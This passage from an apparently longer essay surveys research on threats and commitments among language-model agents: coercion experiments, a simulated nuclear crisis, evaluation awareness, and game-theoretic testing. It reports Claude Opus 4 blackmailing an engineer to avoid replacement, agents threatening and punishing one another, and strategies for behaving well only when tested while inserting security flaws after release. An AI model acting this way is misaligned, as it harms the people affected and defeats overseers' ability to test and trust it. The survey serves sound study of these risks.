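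An AI might also use an early commitment to look for a better deal. The commenter TsviBT suggested that an AI could commit, before thinking about simulations, to finding out which group of possible simulators had the most bargaining power and what that group wanted. In his example, the descendants of ancient relatives of crocodiles had a 20 per cent chance of building a friendly AI, while humans built one in only 0.01 per cent of histories, so the crocodile civilisation would have far more to offer. An AI with this policy would miss Matolcsi's deadline, because identifying that group would require the kind of investigation he forbids.

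Matolcsi doubted that others would outbid humanity for the Earth. He thought some of the people running his simulations would remember fearing that an AI would kill their families, and would give up far more than one planet to prevent that elsewhere. He contrasted these people with crows, none of which had ever wished, during a war with primates, for simulations that would make the primates treat crows well if they won.

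After a private discussion with Matolcsi, Soares withdrew part of his case. He had argued that simulators couldn't concentrate their efforts on AIs that really existed, but he now accepted that they could watch their own region of space for a young civilisation about to build an unaligned AI. He then pointed out that simulators who had found such an AI would have no need to hide. Instead of secretly testing it and giving it two stars for giving its makers one, they could buy its makers from it for one star and give the makers the other. The AI would only have to expect that such buyers might come, and keep its makers, or copies of them, until then. An AI that had made itself unable to understand simulation arguments could still accept this deal.

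## What experiments with language models show

Threat theory assumes that agents can read one another's commitments, that they respond to threats according to what they stand to lose, and that a simulated agent may not know it is simulated. Researchers have begun to test these assumptions on language models, which can act as agents. Developers have since released newer versions of most of the models tested.

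### Reading and writing strategic programs

In a program game, a player has to predict what another program will do by reading its code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested language models on this skill with 239 programs written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best and was right 88 per cent of the time when the code contained no comments or revealing class names, and 84 per cent when every name was a meaningless string. Models did worse on programs that randomise.

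Suppose a reader in the extortion example has this accuracy, judging both real devices and shams correctly 88 per cent of the time, and one threatener in ten has a real device. A device that passes the test then has a 45 per cent chance of being real, so the target pays, because its threshold for paying is 40 per cent. But if a third of targets have bound themselves to refuse, a threatener whose test identifies such a target is only 79 per cent sure that it will refuse. The threatener needs to be 80 per cent sure before it gives up, so it does not give up. Deliberate shams would probably be harder to read than these programs, which nobody wrote to mislead a reader.

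Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on Kimi-K2, an open model, write their own programs. Each program received the opponent's code and played ten rounds. The agents then looked at the results and each other's code, and wrote new programs. Each pairing had ten runs of ten such cycles. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, some were also told to avoid deception, and some were told to deceive where it helped.

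The deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit their opponents but did not substantially outperform them. Over time the programs became simpler and closer to tit for tat. They examined the opponent's code most in the first cycle and much less afterwards, as the agents relied more on what they had learned from earlier play. In evolutionary simulations based on the average scores, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, the agents that aimed only to maximise their score took over the population.

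The agents could write conditional commitments, but each agent could replace its own after ten rounds. Neither game lets one player demand payment under threat of harm.

Models can also help to prove what a program will do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) contains proofs of the outcome for every pairing of eight short programs. People wrote some of the proofs, and an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models produced others, with a proof checker to catch mistakes. This method would suit an extortionist that uses a few lines of ordinary code to control the punishment, but it doesn't make the agent's own neural network any easier to read.

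### Contracts and surrogate goals

Language models can use binding agreements if someone enforces them. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, studied agents that bargain while travelling towards a goal. To cooperate, one agent often has to help first and be repaid later, which tempts the other to defect. Contracts that the agents negotiated themselves could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading. Some of these contracts were compiled to code, while others were in everyday language and needed interpretation.

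*CoopEval* (2026) has models design contracts with side payments, or a mediator that acts for the players according to a plan they all know in advance. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that both worked particularly well among capable models. But everyone can gain from the agreement in these games, so the results don't show whether an agent that uses contracts well in them would also announce a refusal before a threatener commits itself, or whether it would use the same contracts for extortion.

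The experiment on surrogate goals by Oesterheld and colleagues comes closer to extortion. It used 101 scenarios. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario and compared how often a model gave in to each threat. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now several generations old.

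Just instructing a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked badly. Fine-tuning, or training the model further on examples, made its responses to surrogate and ordinary threats most similar. A three-step method did almost as well. The model first decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat, then rewrites it as an ordinary one, and finally answers the rewritten threat in a new session that doesn't include the original.

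The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In a separate set of 1,216 scenarios where money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, it changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 9 points for fine-tuning.

In the three-step method, ordinary code around the model ensures that the session making the decision has a false description of the threat. The method doesn't give the model a new goal. Using code this way could help with credibility, because a threatener can check it more easily than a neural network. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, but the researchers did the training. None of the models in these experiments durably rewrote its own goals, so the theory of self-modification remains untested.

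In preliminary tests, some models also judged threats poorly. Some seemed inclined never to give in. Others, including strong ones, often gave in as readily to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as to harmful ones. Someone with no power to harm such an agent could still extort money from it. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few pointless threats in their training text, where a threat usually concerns something its target cares about. The researchers had to write longer instructions to get varied and sensible behaviour. The target in the extortion example compares a loss of 4 with a loss of 10, but these models did not reliably make that comparison unprompted.

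### How models threaten one another

*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) examines newer models in conversations where one agent tries to coerce another into approving something. The attackers punished the target as a demonstration in 65 per cent of these conversations and made conditional threats in 54 per cent. The rate of conditional threats ranged from zero for some attacking models to nearly 100 per cent for others.

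Two Claude models threatened the target in under 1 per cent of conversations, but each used a tool to punish it in about a quarter of them. All the punishments occurred in only one of three settings. A punishment without a prior threat can't influence the decision it punishes, though it may influence the next one.

The targets' explanations are harder to interpret. In 13 per cent of its refusals, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that approving under coercion would itself be a failure, much as an agent with a policy of refusing threats might. When targets approved, 71 sentences in their messages mentioned the threats or their consequences, but none gave them as a reason for approving. Either the targets approved on the merits, or the threats worked and the targets didn't say so. Telling which would require comparing approval rates with and without threats, because a model's stated reasons may not be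 what drives its behaviour.

### A simulated nuclear crisis

Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) is the most detailed study of threats between models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. Every turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the intention. Neither could see the other's choice until both had chosen.

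At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser move, a large nuclear attack in one and a final nuclear warning in the other, and the simulation's random accidents escalated it to all-out war.

Threats seldom made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level moves, which included signals and threats as well as strikes. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, from a minor one up to surrender. The mildest action any model chose was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 per cent of actions.

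The rules partly explain why the models refused to concede. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game, so conceding while the opponent escalated brought a player closer to defeat. Some of the scenarios also encouraged escalation. Claude justified one aggressive move by citing a line in its instructions about an opportunity that might not come again. The models may well have been playing sensibly, in which case their refusal to concede is weak evidence about what they would do under other rules.

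The 25 per cent figure also doesn't measure how well a binding threat works, because neither side had a commitment device. A player could announce an attack without penalty and then do something else. We also don't know how often opponents would have de-escalated without a threat. With the payoffs of the extortion example, a threat that succeeds one time in four still earns the threatener an average of 0.25 units, but a failed nuclear threat harms the threatener far more than a failed threat does in that example.

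The announcements matched the actions about 70 per cent of the time overall, but only half the time for Gemini. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced in 84 per cent of its actions. It went further than it had announced in 70 per cent of its mid-level actions and 60 per cent of its high-level ones, and at those levels it almost never bluffed by announcing more than it did. Its opponents could see this record but did not adjust to it.

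GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when the scenario had a deadline. Without one, it usually announced restraint and followed through, and it lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight, and its median peak on the escalation scale rose from 175 to 900. On that scale, 450 is tactical nuclear use and 1,000 is total war. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack on the 19th, just before the deadline. Its opponent, Gemini, had expected a conventional attack, partly because GPT-5.2 had a record of doing less than it announced.

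Backward induction gives one reason to expect such a change, since a player with no turns left has no use for a reputation for restraint. But Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other details of those scenarios may also have mattered.

When models played against copies of themselves, credibility did not determine whether the crisis escalated. Two copies of Claude rated each other highly credible, but they escalated to nuclear weapons on turn 4, and the game ended on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, and they played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. An opponent may attack first if it believes you will attack, and may either hold back or take advantage of you if it believes you will hold back. Each pair played only one game, so the contrast is only suggestive.

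Role-play also makes the results harder to interpret. The instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures, and Gemini wrote that its unpredictable reputation was "a tool, not just a trait". Gemini may have been reasoning about strategy in the way Schelling described, or acting out the character it had been given. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its own style in each role. That consistency is good evidence that the models differ from one another, but much weaker evidence of what any of them would do with real weapons, because a model that treats the crisis as fiction has no reason to avoid a war in it.

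### Telling a test from real use

Deterring an AI by simulating it requires copies that can't tell they are copies. Current models can often tell a test from ordinary use, at least when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 records of conversations and coding sessions came from a test (413 did) or from real use (333 did).

Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. The newest model from each of the three commercial developers scored highest in its family.

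This followed a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, which used 1,000 records from 61 sources. Li and colleagues report that the study's best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on records of agents at work. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), the best model still did worse than a simple human baseline.

The models also judged the records partly by their author's style. Every model tested for this effect rated real sessions written by one Claude model as the most like real use. And recognising a familiar kind of exam question is much easier than detecting a simulation built to deceive.

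Even so, partial recognition could matter to a simulator. Suppose an AI thinks it is equally likely to be simulated or real and can classify 80 per cent of cases correctly, which is roughly what a score of 0.89 implies if its ratings are normally distributed. When its surroundings look real, the chance that it is simulated falls to 20 per cent. That is below the 35 per cent needed to make compliance worthwhile in the earlier example, but well above the 9 per cent at which Matolcsi's offer of ten planets for one becomes attractive.

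### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six models could separate test prompts from ordinary ones with a score above 0.7 in every model. The paper also describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess one frontier model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

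The evidence is mixed on whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues, in which compliance differed between contexts by more than 1 per cent for only five of 25 models. It also cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that a model's remarks about being tested had limited effect on what it did. By contrast, *Xeno-Interpretability* describes experiments in which explicit reasoning about a test made covert misbehaviour less common, and removing that reasoning made it more common. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour.

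Interventions of this kind are better evidence of cause and effect than a model's own remarks, though altering a model's internal activity may change more than one belief. Both sets of results can be right if models act on something they recognize but don't always state.

In a test that Anthropic reported in 2025, Claude Opus 4 learned that a different model would replace it and had access to information about an extramarital affair. It threatened to reveal the affair in 84 per cent of runs (quoted in Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025, *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*). In Anthropic's later study *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail much more often in runs where it said the scenario was real than in runs where it said it was being tested.

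If the stated belief caused the difference, tests that models recognise will understate how often they make threats. But nobody assigned the beliefs at random, so the difference may have another cause. The same reasoning might lead a model both to call the scenario a test and to reject blackmail, or a model that was already going to blackmail someone might call the scenario real as part of an excuse.

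### Testing an agent that behaves strategically

Kovařík and colleagues use game theory to work out what a test can reveal about an AI that is trying to pass it. In their example, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and, if it passes them all, uses it 10,000 times. A misaligned assistant aims to insert security flaws after release. If it can always recognise a test, it behaves well in all 1,000, and the company learns nothing about what it will do later.

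An assistant that can't tell tests from real use has to misbehave at the same rate in both. If it gains from release only by inserting flaws, its best rate is about one task in 1,000. It then has a 37 per cent chance of passing every test, and if it passes, it inserts about ten flaws after release. The tests therefore catch most such assistants and limit how many flaws the rest insert.

Between these extremes, the result depends on whether the clues appear in real tasks or in tests. If real tasks often contain unmistakable signs that they are real, the assistant can behave well whenever it is unsure and misbehave only when it sees such a sign, so more tests don't help. If the unmistakable signs appear in tests instead, an ambiguous task is probably real and the assistant may misbehave on it, so an ambiguous test can catch it.

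The same reasoning applies to a threatener that runs a copy of its target to see whether the target will pay. A target that recognises the test can refuse during the test and still pay when the threat is real. Suppose the target classifies both tests and real threats correctly 80 per cent of the time, and the threatener binds itself only if the copy pays. In the extortion example, the threatener then binds itself one time in five, and the target loses about 1 unit on average instead of 4.

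But this works only if the threatener trusts the test. A threatener that knows what the target is doing expects 0.6 units if it relies on the test and 3 if it binds itself straight away without testing, so it skips the test. The target then mistakes one real threat in five for a test, refuses, and is punished. Its average loss rises to 5.2 units, more than it would lose by always paying.
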